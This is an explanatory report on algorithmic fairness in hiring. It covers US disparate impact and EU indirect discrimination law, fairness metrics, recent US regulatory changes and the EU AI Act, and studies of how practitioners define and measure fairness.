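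The second kind of claim is disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the workers didn't need to prove intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

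Such a case now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, is critical of the doctrine, but the steps come from the statute. They are easiest to follow with the hiring tool from the worked example, which selects 45 of 100 applicants from group A and 24 of 100 from group B.

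First, a rejected applicant from B must show that a particular practice causes a disparity, not just that the workforce is unbalanced. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaska salmon cannery showed that nonwhite people held most of the cannery jobs and few of the others, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for them to identify the hiring practice responsible. Here the practice is obviously the hiring tool. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and they often treat more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. This gap is about 3.1 standard deviations. If only 20 people had applied from each group and the tool had selected 9 and 5, the gap would be 1.3 standard deviations and the case would be weak, even though the impact ratio would hardly change (0.56 instead of 0.53).

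The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer would point out that the tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and only 10% of unqualified ones. That is a good defence as long as the record of who was qualified is sound.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that works equally well and has less impact. Suppose a rival tool, which scores a short work sample, gives the same results for group A but selects 20 qualified and 12 unqualified people from B. Both tools make 12 mistakes in group B, since the original rejected 4 qualified people and selected 8 unqualified ones. With the rival, the impact ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.71. The applicant would call the tools equally effective, but the employer would object that recruiters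 must interview eight more people to find four more qualified ones. A judge can't settle this without deciding how bad it is to miss a qualified candidate compared with wasting an interview. Chien and colleagues list the search for equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithms among the problems researchers could help with in such cases.

So an applicant can prove an impact ratio of 0.53 and still lose. But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that balancing the numbers later in the process does not excuse an employer's use of a test that screened out black candidates.

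### An indirect discrimination case in the European Union

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. Computer scientists often equate it with disparate treatment, but Weerts and colleagues point out that it requires no intent and so covers more cases. It can even cover treatment based on a proxy, if the proxy is inseparable from the characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex. Employers can justify direct discrimination only under a few exceptions written into the law.

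Indirect discrimination is closer to disparate impact. The EU's Court of Justice introduced the concept in a case about Bilka-Kaufhaus, a company that gave pensions only to full-time staff, when far more women than men worked part-time. *Kalliri*, a 2017 case, concerned a Greek police rule that applicants had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex, so it was not direct discrimination, but it excluded most women.

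The applicant starts by comparing groups. In *Kalliri* the groups were women and men, and the disadvantage was plain from their heights. The comparison is more open to argument with the hiring tool, because the court could compare everyone who applied or only those with the diploma that the advertisement asked for. If fewer people in B have the diploma, the second comparison could make most of the gap disappear.

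Next, the applicant must show a "particular disadvantage", or at least enough evidence to raise a reasonable suspicion of one. Statistics can help, but Weerts and colleagues note that they are optional. EU law has nothing like the four-fifths rule. Once the applicant has raised the suspicion, the employer must prove that no discrimination occurred or justify the practice.

To justify the practice, the employer has to pass a proportionality test, which requires the practice to serve a legitimate aim and to be appropriate and necessary for achieving that aim. In *Kalliri*, the Court accepted that the police need to be able to do their job, but doubted that the height rule was a suitable way to ensure this. Some police work, such as directing traffic, doesn't seem to require much physical force, and the police could have tested applicants' fitness directly.

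US and EU law differ over who must prove whether a less harmful alternative exists. In the United States, the applicant must find an alternative and prove that it works as well. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) says that in the EU, the party claiming a justification must show that no less harmful means would do. This difference matters a great deal to an applicant who has never seen the software. But her case may never reach that stage. The paper points out that people who never see a job advertisement don't know that an algorithm showed it to others, and that the EU has little case law on indirect discrimination to guide them.

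Both systems also leave out some unfairness that an engineer could measure easily, for example by computing a separate selection rate for black women. EU discrimination directives do not protect people on low incomes, and for goods and services they protect only race or ethnic origin and sex. In *Parris*, the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination on age and sexual orientation combined when the applicant could not prove it on either ground alone. Xiang and Raji describe a similar problem in US courts for black women who could not show discrimination against black people in general or against women in general.

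### Matching metrics to legal ideas

Xiang and Raji argue that researchers on algorithmic fairness often misunderstand the legal terms they borrow. Technical papers describe disparate impact as unequal outcomes, but showing unequal outcomes is only the first step of a legal case. The papers describe disparate treatment as any use of a protected attribute, whereas a US court asks about the employer's intent. An algorithm has no intent, so Xiang and Raji doubt that the concept applies to the software itself.

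The table pairs each metric with the nearest legal idea.

| Metric | Nearest legal idea | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The disparity that opens a disparate impact or indirect discrimination case | The employer may be able to justify the gap |
| Conditional statistical parity | Comparing people in similar situations | Someone must decide which features can legitimately explain a gap |
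| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Job-relatedness | Selection rates can still differ, so an applicant can still bring a case |
| Predictive parity, calibration | Evidence that a test predicts performance | A less harmful test might predict equally well |
| Individual fairness | The principle of treating like cases alike | Courts have no formula for similarity, and indirect discrimination sometimes requires treating unlike people differently |
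| Counterfactual fairness | Treatment "because of" sex, or the EU's comparison with how another person would have been treated | A causal model of the applicant's life does not reveal the employer's motive |

Under guidelines American regulators wrote in 1978, a test is unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not show up in job performance. This definition does not exactly match any of those above. The hiring tool does well by it, because the groups' selection rates differ by 21 percentage points, while their shares of qualified applicants differ by 30. An engineer who followed the guidelines would therefore flag the tool under the four-fifths rule but find no sign of unfairness under the definition of test fairness.

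For the EU, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a metric designed to fit the law, called conditional demographic disparity. It starts from a simple comparison:

demographic disparity of B = B's share of rejected applicants − B's share of selected applicants

Group B makes up 58% of the people the hiring tool rejects (76 of 131) and 35% of those it selects (24 of 69), a disparity of 23 percentage points. The conditional version of this measure calculates the disparity within each set of comparable applicants and averages the results, weighted by the size of each set. Suppose the job requires a certificate, which 60 applicants from A and 32 from B hold, and the tool selects three quarters of the holders from each group and nobody else. It still selects 45 people from A and 24 from B, but B makes up 35% of both the rejected and the selected certificate holders, so the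 disparity among holders is zero.

That result clears the employer if the job can't be done without the certificate, because the original gap then has an innocent explanation. If the certificate is unnecessary, the metric has hidden the discrimination. The height rule in *Kalliri* is an extreme case of this. Among applicants taller than 1.70 metres, it treated women and men identically, but no court would accept that as a defence, because the height rule itself was being challenged.

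Wachter and her co-authors reasonably reply that they offered the metric as a common form of evidence for judges, who would still decide which conditions are legitimate. This use helps because an employer has to name the feature that supposedly explains the gap, and the applicant can then challenge it. But the metric can't serve as an automatic test of legality. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained models on three standard datasets with demographic parity as a constraint. The correction performed differently on each, and they similarly conclude that such a system's legality depends on the case and the justification.

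### Why an employer can't simply adjust the scores

An employer might raise an impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.8 by lowering the cutoff for group B. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment-related tests, or to adjust the scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cutoffs are also a standard way to equalize error rates, so the ban makes both demographic parity and equalized odds harder to achieve.

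The legality of other corrections is less certain because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that no black firefighters would be promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost a disparate impact suit. Xiang and Raji report that some scholars take this to mean that correcting an algorithm's bias after the fact may be illegal. Others read the case more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for a particular exam, which people assessed by software seldom do.

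On the narrower reading, an employer could compare several tools on old applications before anyone applies and pick the one with the least disparity among those that perform well. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that would count against an employer who chose the work-sample tool because of its better impact ratio. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact case, where an employer can lose for refusing that kind of alternative.

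An algorithm can have a disparate impact even if the protected attribute is deleted from its data. In 2019, the US housing department proposed shielding landlords and lenders from disparate impact claims if their algorithms used neither protected attributes nor close proxies. Xiang and Raji object that leaving out these variables does not rule out the algorithm as the cause of the disparity. An employer who never records applicants' sex also cannot compute a group metric comparing men and women. Recording an attribute to test a tool is different from using it to decide who gets an interview, but critics of disparate impact worry that recording it will lead to using it in decisions.

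European employers face similar limits. Using sex or ethnic origin to set a cutoff would normally be direct discrimination. The Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, but only if they still assess each candidate individually, which a fixed adjustment in software does not do.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths (80%) rule began in California. In 1971, the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of experts on employment testing, and the state included the rule in guidelines published the next year. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978.

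Under those guidelines, the agencies treated a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it with evidence linking it to the job. Chien and colleagues write that the Supreme Court endorsed the four-fifths rule in *Griggs*, but this must be a mistake. The Court decided *Griggs* in 1971, before California published its guidelines, and the opinion contains no such ratio.

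On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the guidelines, the main official source of the four-fifths rule, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports. SHRM describes the rescission as a final rule. In July the agency had planned for it to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Private companies and local governments can still use the ratio, and New York City's law on auditing hiring software requires employers to publish it.

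### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The December vote came at the end of a longer campaign. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and the EEOC's guidelines remained in place.

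In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. On 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. The office reasons that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, it argues, so an employer who can be sued over a disparity will watch the racial numbers and make decisions to improve them. The office concludes that the government, which may not discriminate by race itself, may not pressure private employers to do so either. Its main example is New Haven, which risked a lawsuit whether it kept the exam results or discarded them.

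The office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a means of detecting intentional discrimination. It would narrow all three steps of a case:

- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, from the first filing onwards.
- The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and school-leaving requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
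- The worker must prove that an alternative works equally well, with cost included. If its merits are "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

On this reading, an impact ratio of 0.53 is a clue about the employer's motives, whereas under *Griggs* it could start a case against the practice itself, whatever the motive. The office still accepts that statistics can support a claim of intentional discrimination. It also leaves the law on age discrimination unchanged.

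The worry about quotas is serious, since an employer can easily reach 0.8 by cutting group A's selections. But a ratio alone never decided a case, because an employer with a job-related test had a defence. The office replies that the defence was too hard to use. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third, and argues that firms would rather adjust their numbers. That is a decent argument for simpler paperwork, but it doesn't show that almost any plausible reason should be enough. The office's own list is also hard to reconcile with precedent. It presumes that a high school requirement is job-related, but this is one of the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office suggests that there was a serious risk of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, whose jobs had been segregated by race,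 but the Court ruled on the assumption that there had been no such intent.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, but the firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. Federal agencies acted on it quickly. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC rescinded separate 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. In August the Labor Department dropped its copy of the 1978 guidelines along with its affirmative action rules for federal contractors, according to HR Daily Advisor.

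On the day it voted on the guidelines, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop collecting workforce demographics. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had reported their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) gives both sides' arguments. Lucas says that companies used the figures to set diversity targets and then hired and promoted by race and sex to meet them, and that investigators can still subpoena data when they need it. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replies that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but will make it harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, says that investigators could quickly tell from the reports which employers to look at.

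The EEOC has also estimated that the reports take employers 5.2 million hours and cost them about $273 million a year. Losing the reports does limited harm to software testing, because they listed who worked at a company, not who applied, so nobody could have calculated a hiring tool's impact ratio from them. They were more useful for choosing which company's tool to investigate. A subpoena is a poor replacement for that, because investigators have to pick a company before they can issue one.

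Title VII has not changed. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, and the three steps are still in the statute. The National Law Review explains that employers lose an officially approved method for proving that a test is job-related. Courts may still treat the old validation principles as persuasive, so the review advises employers to keep their records. In July, the EEOC was addressing the duty to keep selection records by race and sex in a separate proposal, which still had to go through public comment.

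### State laws and the EU's AI Act

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, an employer in Illinois breaks the state's civil rights law if its use of AI in hiring has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination rules to automated decisions, and a court may consider whether the employer tested its system for bias. Neither state sets a numerical limit.

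Colorado's law is the least settled. Its 2024 AI Act would require developers and users of certain systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as software for filtering job applications. Article 10 requires them to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires safeguards against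 biased outputs feeding back into the system.

The Act names no fairness metric and sets no threshold, so a company chooses its own. The company must record in its technical documentation which metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and an inspector can read that record. For what counts as discrimination, the Act relies on existing EU law, including its tests of particular disadvantage and proportionality.

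The EU has taken the opposite approach from Washington to collecting protected attributes. European data protection law normally restricts the processing of sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, health or religion. The AI Act makes an exception where a company strictly needs such data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must protect the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

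The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools, to December 2027 at the latest, because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards meant to specify how companies can comply.

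## What practitioners mean by fairness and how they choose a metric

The EU's AI Act leaves the choice of a fairness metric to the company that builds the system, so in practice data scientists, engineers and their managers decide. When researchers ask them what fairness means, most talk about good data or a well-behaved model. Few use a fairness metric to measure it.

### Definitions that practitioners give

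*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports the widest recent set of interviews, with 26 people working on AI projects. Most were researchers, engineers or data scientists in teams of 4 to 12, with about four and a half years' experience on average. Their projects ran in 23 countries, though some participants had worked in several. The invitations, mostly on LinkedIn, didn't mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average and covered topics from what fairness means to how teams handle deadlines.

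Participants could define fairness in more than one way. Twelve defined it in terms of the data, which should be balanced, accurate and representative. Ten defined it in terms of the model, which should work equally well for everyone or ignore attributes such as gender. Four described an ethical responsibility, and one of them said he had no way to quantify it. Another participant said he was hearing of fairness for the first time.

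Balanced data, the most popular answer, does little to show whether a system is fair. The hiring tool from the worked example had 100 applicants from each group, and its impact ratio was still 0.53. Participants also tended to confuse balance across groups with balance across outcomes. Engineers often want similar numbers of each outcome so that a model learns to recognise both. One participant gave the example of a medical dataset with more patients than healthy people. That imbalance may produce a poor model, but it is only unfair if the errors fall more heavily on some group. Another participant described a system that kept making mistakes with black people in Ecuador because its data came from the United States, which is a fairness problem under almost any definition.

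Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Fairness*, got similarly varied answers from 22 practitioners, 13 of them in Australia, although they recruited only people who had dealt with fairness problems at work. Ten said that a fair system has little or no bias. Thirteen, including one of those ten, named some other good quality. Five named accuracy, four named transparency or something close to it, and one named reproducibility, which even a hiring tool that rejected every woman could have.

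What practitioners can read on the subject is not much more specific. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, searched Google for non-academic documents such as blog posts, reports and technical articles. They kept 65 documents, which contained 78 passages defining fairness. These were the five most common kinds of definition:

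| Kind of definition | Passages (of 78) |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination or equal treatment | 18 |
| Dependent on context, ethics or social norms | 18 |
| By reference to sensitive attributes such as race or age | 13 |
| Formal, causal or based on the model | 9 |
| Statistical, such as equal selection rates or true positive rates | 8 |

Only the last two kinds, which make up about a fifth of the passages, come close to something an engineer could compute. The same three researchers did both the review and the interviews, so the review is not independent support for the interviews. Some of the text may also have come from people who don't build AI. One of the sample passages, on how long to keep a system's logs, closely follows the wording of the AI Act. But the review gives a reasonable idea of what an engineer would find by searching the web for a definition.

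### How a concern becomes a requirement

Practitioners more often start from the data, whereas the values hierarchy and IEEE 7000 start from a value and work down to a requirement. Of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, ten said they first noticed an imbalance or a suspicious feature and then turned it into a requirement. Three described a more formal process with documents and measurements, and two relied on experts or other departments.

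One researcher's team settled on the requirement that "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". Someone could test this after setting a tolerance, but it concerns equal treatment of roads, and whether it protects any group of people depends on who lives along them. Another team met with the finance department and agreed to exclude a feature it called "special abilities". This exclusion is even easier to test, but it doesn't rule out a disparate impact.

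A team that starts from the data also finds only the problems visible in it. If managers underrated people from group B, for example, nothing in the dataset looks wrong.

Participants hardly mentioned the people their systems make decisions about. Ten said they gathered fairness requirements by consulting others, mainly supervisors, experts, colleagues and clients. When a requirement needed interpreting, nine turned to technical or domain experts, seven to wider teams that included testers and designers, and four to managers. Eleven kept some record on a shared platform such as Jira or Google Drive, while ten had no official documentation, so an applicant who wanted to dispute their teams' choices would have no official record to consult.

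### Accuracy in place of a fairness metric

At most three of the 26 participants checked their systems with fairness metrics. Two of the paper's tables give different counts. One lists 3 participants who used explicit fairness metrics, 12 who used no metrics or only improvised checks, and 11 who used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. The other lists 2, 8 and 16 for the same groups.

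One data science manager used demographic parity, equalized odds, the impact ratio, calibration and individual fairness, and displayed the trade-offs with Fairlearn. A researcher named equal opportunity and demographic parity. The paper doesn't explain how either of them decided which metric to prioritize when metrics conflict. Ferrara lists several decision diagrams for choosing a metric, but the participants didn't name any such diagrams among their tools.

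The terminology is confusing. Boufaied and colleagues, for example, write that a system is very unlikely to achieve both demographic parity and statistical parity, but these are two names for the same condition.

Accuracy is a bad substitute for any of these metrics. One participant said of a covid dataset that a model with accuracy above 80% was fair. The hiring tool passes this test because it is right about 85 of the 100 applicants in group A and 88 of the 100 in group B, and B seems to do slightly better. If the tool rejected everyone in group B, it would still be right about the 80 who were unqualified. Its overall accuracy would be 82.5%, so it would still be fair by this participant's standard.

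After that answer, the interviewers gave him a definition of fairness and an example, and his later answers improved. The paper reports that participants' understanding generally grew during the conversation, but some of this growth must have come from the interviewers' teaching, so the first answers are better evidence of the understanding of fairness that people bring to their work.

These interviews show that some working teams treat accuracy as fairness and how they explain it, but they can't show how common the practice is. Even if the 26 had been a random sample, finding three users of fairness metrics would be consistent with a true share of about 2% to 30%. The participants were volunteers, and people tend to exaggerate their good habits on a subject like fairness, so the true share among similar teams may be near the bottom of that range. The sample included no large companies with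 dedicated fairness staff, where the share might well be higher.

Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of experience or regions, and take this to suggest that the weaknesses are "structural and industry-wide". But with 26 people across 23 countries, they could hardly have detected a difference. Their list of challenges is probably incomplete too, because a new one, the use of AI-generated images, came up in the last interview.

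*I think this is fair* (2025) reports that when AI experts do use a fairness metric, they often choose demographic parity or another group metric, because such metrics are easier to implement and common in legal and compliance work. It also reports that they tend to apply one metric throughout. Both claims are plausible, but the paper draws them from earlier literature, not from its own interviews.

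### What has changed since the first interviews

Kenneth Holstein and co-authors did the first systematic study of how industry practitioners work on fairness, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018). They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten major companies and surveyed another 267. At the time, researchers were mostly working on statistical definitions and on algorithms to remove bias from models. Practitioners cared more about collecting better data and how to audit a system when they knew little about users' demographics.

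The software has improved since then. Free toolkits such as Fairlearn calculate the standard metrics, although teams may simply accept a toolkit's default. The systems have also changed, and several participants in 2025 worried about language models that invent facts or behave unpredictably. One tested a chatbot by sending it the same query on behalf of Christians and Muslims, and called it fair if the results were equal. Her team also rephrased its queries many times and kept the versions for which the chatbot's responses changed least with sensitive attributes. Using those queries as the test would make the chatbot look fairer than it is.

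Practitioners in both studies were preoccupied with data, but the studies don't establish a trend because one sampled large companies and the other mostly small and medium-sized teams. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that Holstein and co-authors did not match practitioners' concerns with suitable metrics. Boufaied and colleagues didn't either.

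### Three reactions to the same disparity

Practitioners who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether anything needs fixing. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision). In one of their invented scenarios, an agent assigns jobs to field workers. It gives more work to people who accept overtime and irregular hours, which favours men, younger workers and people without children. Some customers use the agent's recommendations to help decide bonuses and promotions.

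Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh values such as fairness against privacy or performance, because practitioners in an earlier survey had been more likely than the public to prioritise fairness. Most participants rarely reasoned that way. Some asked what was legal and what the customer wanted. One engineer compared an agent to a note-taking app, arguing that nobody would blame the app if a robber used it to plan a robbery. Others wanted technical safeguards and a human to make the final decision. A third group appealed directly to morality, including a scientist who said that a correlation with gender, parental status or age showed that the agent was unfair.

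These reactions lead to different requirements. Taken literally, the scientist's view demands something like demographic parity in the assignment of jobs. A requirement for human review may set no limit on the gap between groups. The engineer would leave the decision to the customer. Someone who considered availability a legitimate criterion could choose conditional statistical parity, which here would compare only workers with the same availability, and might find nothing wrong.

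The three styles of reasoning are a useful description, but 11 interviews can't show that practitioners divide into three types. Sorting the answers also required interpretation. For example, the paper quotes an engineering manager to illustrate the style based on safeguards, but also describes the same manager as consistently focused on the customer.

### How hiring professionals judged five definitions

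In the studies so far, practitioners mostly defined fairness in their own words. Sarkar and Liem (2024), in *It's the most fair thing to do*, instead showed five standard definitions to 17 people in the Netherlands who work on hiring or diversity, including an HR manager, a recruiter and a chief executive. They would be more likely to use a hiring tool than to build one. The researchers explained each definition in plain words and with a picture. They didn't mention algorithms, since people may judge the same decision differently if a machine makes it.

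Participants rated each definition from 1 to 5 on how well they understood it, how fair it was and how much it would help gender diversity. They also discussed how practical each definition was, but did not score this.

| Definition | Understood? | Fair? | Good for gender diversity? | Main practical worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | Divided | More doubters than supporters | Leaves the majority in place |
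| Equal opportunity | Yes | Mostly no | Many said no | Relies on earlier decisions |
| Calibration | Often not | Mostly no or unsure | Mostly no or unsure | Nobody knows where the scores come from |
| Individual fairness | Yes | Mostly yes | Divided | No two people are really alike |
| Counterfactual fairness | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly unsure | Whether gender should play any part in selection |

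The judgments diverged because a rule can treat applicants alike and still leave the workforce as it was. In the study's example, 70 men and 30 women apply. Under demographic parity with a selection rate of 30%, 21 men and 9 women are selected, so women are 30% of the applicants and 30% of those selected. This raises the company's share of women only if that share is below 30%. One managing director, whose company was 25% women, expected it to help. Several others wanted a higher selection rate for women, or at least one woman on every shortlist. None of the five definitions requires either, and a higher rate for women would violate demographic parity.

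Individual fairness was hard to object to but difficult to apply. One participant imagined a man and a woman who finished their PhDs in the same year and had each published 16 papers, but the woman had taken maternity leave twice, so she had been more productive in the time she had. Whether the two count as similar depends on the distance d in the formula, and someone has to decide whether d accounts for the leave. The participant whose words gave the study its title called this definition the most fair thing to do and said in the same sentence that it made no sense.

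Equal opportunity was rated low partly because of how the researchers set up the study. They used the choices of an imaginary earlier selection committee as the record of who was qualified. Participants objected that the new selection would copy the committee's biases. That is a good objection to the record, but it doesn't show that they would reject equal opportunity if they trusted the record.

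Sarkar and Liem also say that they could include only definitions that ignore false negatives, because employers don't know how rejected candidates would have done. But equal opportunity depends on false negatives, because it compares true positive rates. Using the committee's choices avoids the problem only if the committee was right about everyone it rejected.

After seeing all five definitions, participants again rated how fair each one was. Individual and counterfactual fairness lost some support but kept a majority, and opinions on demographic parity were the most evenly spread. Sarkar and Liem draw no statistical conclusions from 17 people, and many participants hesitated to give a number, so their reasons are more informative than their scores.

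### What narrows the choice inside a team

A team can only use metrics that it has the data to calculate. The Dutch professionals whom Sarkar and Liem consulted before their main study said that employers recorded applicants' gender but not their ethnicity or nationality, so they could compare men with women but not one ethnic group with another. Data protection rules also stopped them from keeping applicants' information without consent, and they had no way to track rejected applicants.

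An employer that can observe later performance only for the people it selected can't use equal opportunity or equalized odds, but it can still check demographic parity. It may also be able to check predictive parity, which concerns only the people selected. Missing data can therefore largely determine the choice of metric before anyone has argued about what fairness means.

Some obstacles are inside companies. Fourteen of the 22 practitioners Pant and colleagues interviewed found it hard to get suitable data. One said that another team collected the data and that her own team couldn't know what it was getting. Others mentioned the price of datasets or the lack of images of black people.

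Deadlines leave practitioners with fewer metrics to choose from, and often they use none. When fairness competed with performance, usability or a delivery date, 16 of the 26 participants in Boufaied and colleagues' study left it out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, including one who would deliver on time but tell the customer which fairness problems remained. Four put fairness first, and two of them said they would extend a deadline for it. Yet only one of the 26 named lack of time when asked about the challenges of applying fairness. For most of the others, the low priority of fairness from the start seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lack of time.

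In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier research had attributed gaps between how fairness tools were meant to work and how teams used them to organisational factors. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 specialists about business constraints on measuring fairness. They argue that many methods researchers propose assume ideal conditions.

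Authority matters as much as time, because engineers often interpret what fairness requires but clients and managers decide what the team works on. The data science manager with the long list of metrics said that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement. A developer on another project said that his team had faced no trade-off because it had no fairness requirement. An engineer on such a team could still calculate the hiring tool's impact ratio as 0.53, but nobody would have to act on the result.

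## Surveys that ask people to rate or select values

Managers and clients largely decide whether fairness becomes a requirement, and they weigh it against other goals, such as privacy, accuracy or an early release. To learn how people rank these values, researchers usually show them a list and ask them to rate each item or select the few most important. This method suits questions about importance, but researchers rarely use it to ask which definition of fairness people accept, even though the definition given in the survey can affect the results.

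### How a ranking survey is built

Researchers usually take their list of values from AI ethics guidelines published by companies, governments and academics. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) started with Anna Jobin and co-authors' 2019 review of guidelines, then added system performance because developers often use it to compare models. Their final list had 12 values. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, took 21 principles from their own review of the literature.

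How a survey divides values into items can affect how they rank. Fairness and justice are a single item in Jobin's review but two items in the list of 21, and the list of 12 has separate items for fairness and inclusiveness. If people may select only five values, someone who cares mostly about discrimination might pick fairness, inclusiveness or both, so the count for fairness depends partly on which other values are listed.

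Each value needs an explanation that ordinary people understand. Jakesch and colleagues tested their explanations in four pilot surveys with 320 people in total. Participants struggled with "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They changed "autonomy" to "human autonomy" so that nobody would think of self-driving cars, and dropped "trust" because it overlapped with other values. Khan and colleagues had three outside experts review their questionnaire, and kept both "non-maleficence" and "beneficence".

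The best way to sample the public is at random. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used a Pew Research Center panel recruited by randomly drawing home addresses, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. A cheaper method is to fill quotas from people who have signed up for online surveys. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) recruited 3,524 US adults this way and matched them to the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The researchers warn that people recruited this way may still differ from other adults in their comfort with technology. There is no register of AI practitioners, so researchers recruit them through mailing lists, conferences and social media, and survey whoever chooses to reply.

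Some online respondents click without reading, which tends to make groups look more alike than they are. Jakesch and colleagues described four AI systems and each time asked participants to confirm what kind of system it was. They removed everyone who failed more than one of these checks. That left 516 of 743 members of the public, 607 of 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI models) and 140 of 175 practitioners. The checks improve the data, but the researchers had matched the public sample to the US census, and after losing 31% of its members it may no longer match.

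Finally, the researchers count or average the answers and rank the values. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the values are, so a difference of one place may reflect the answer of a single person or of half the sample.

### Fifth place and seventh place

Khan and colleagues report that fairness ranked fifth among "lawmakers" and seventh among practitioners. They surveyed 99 people in 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022, in English and Chinese, recruiting through industry contacts, law forums and social media. Most of the lawmakers were probably lawyers. The paper gives lawyers as its example of the group, and the 29 people it counts as lawmakers match the 29% of respondents who were law practitioners.

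The table shows how many people in each group endorsed six of the 21 principles, with the ranks that the paper gives them.

| Principle | Lawyers who endorsed it | Rank | Practitioners who endorsed it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 25 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 24 | 2 | 45 | 2 |
| Human dignity | 24 | 2 | 44 | 3 |
| Fairness | 21 | 5 | 39 | 7 |
| Justice | 20 | 6 | 41 | 5 |
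| Explainability | 19 | 7 | 38 | 8 |

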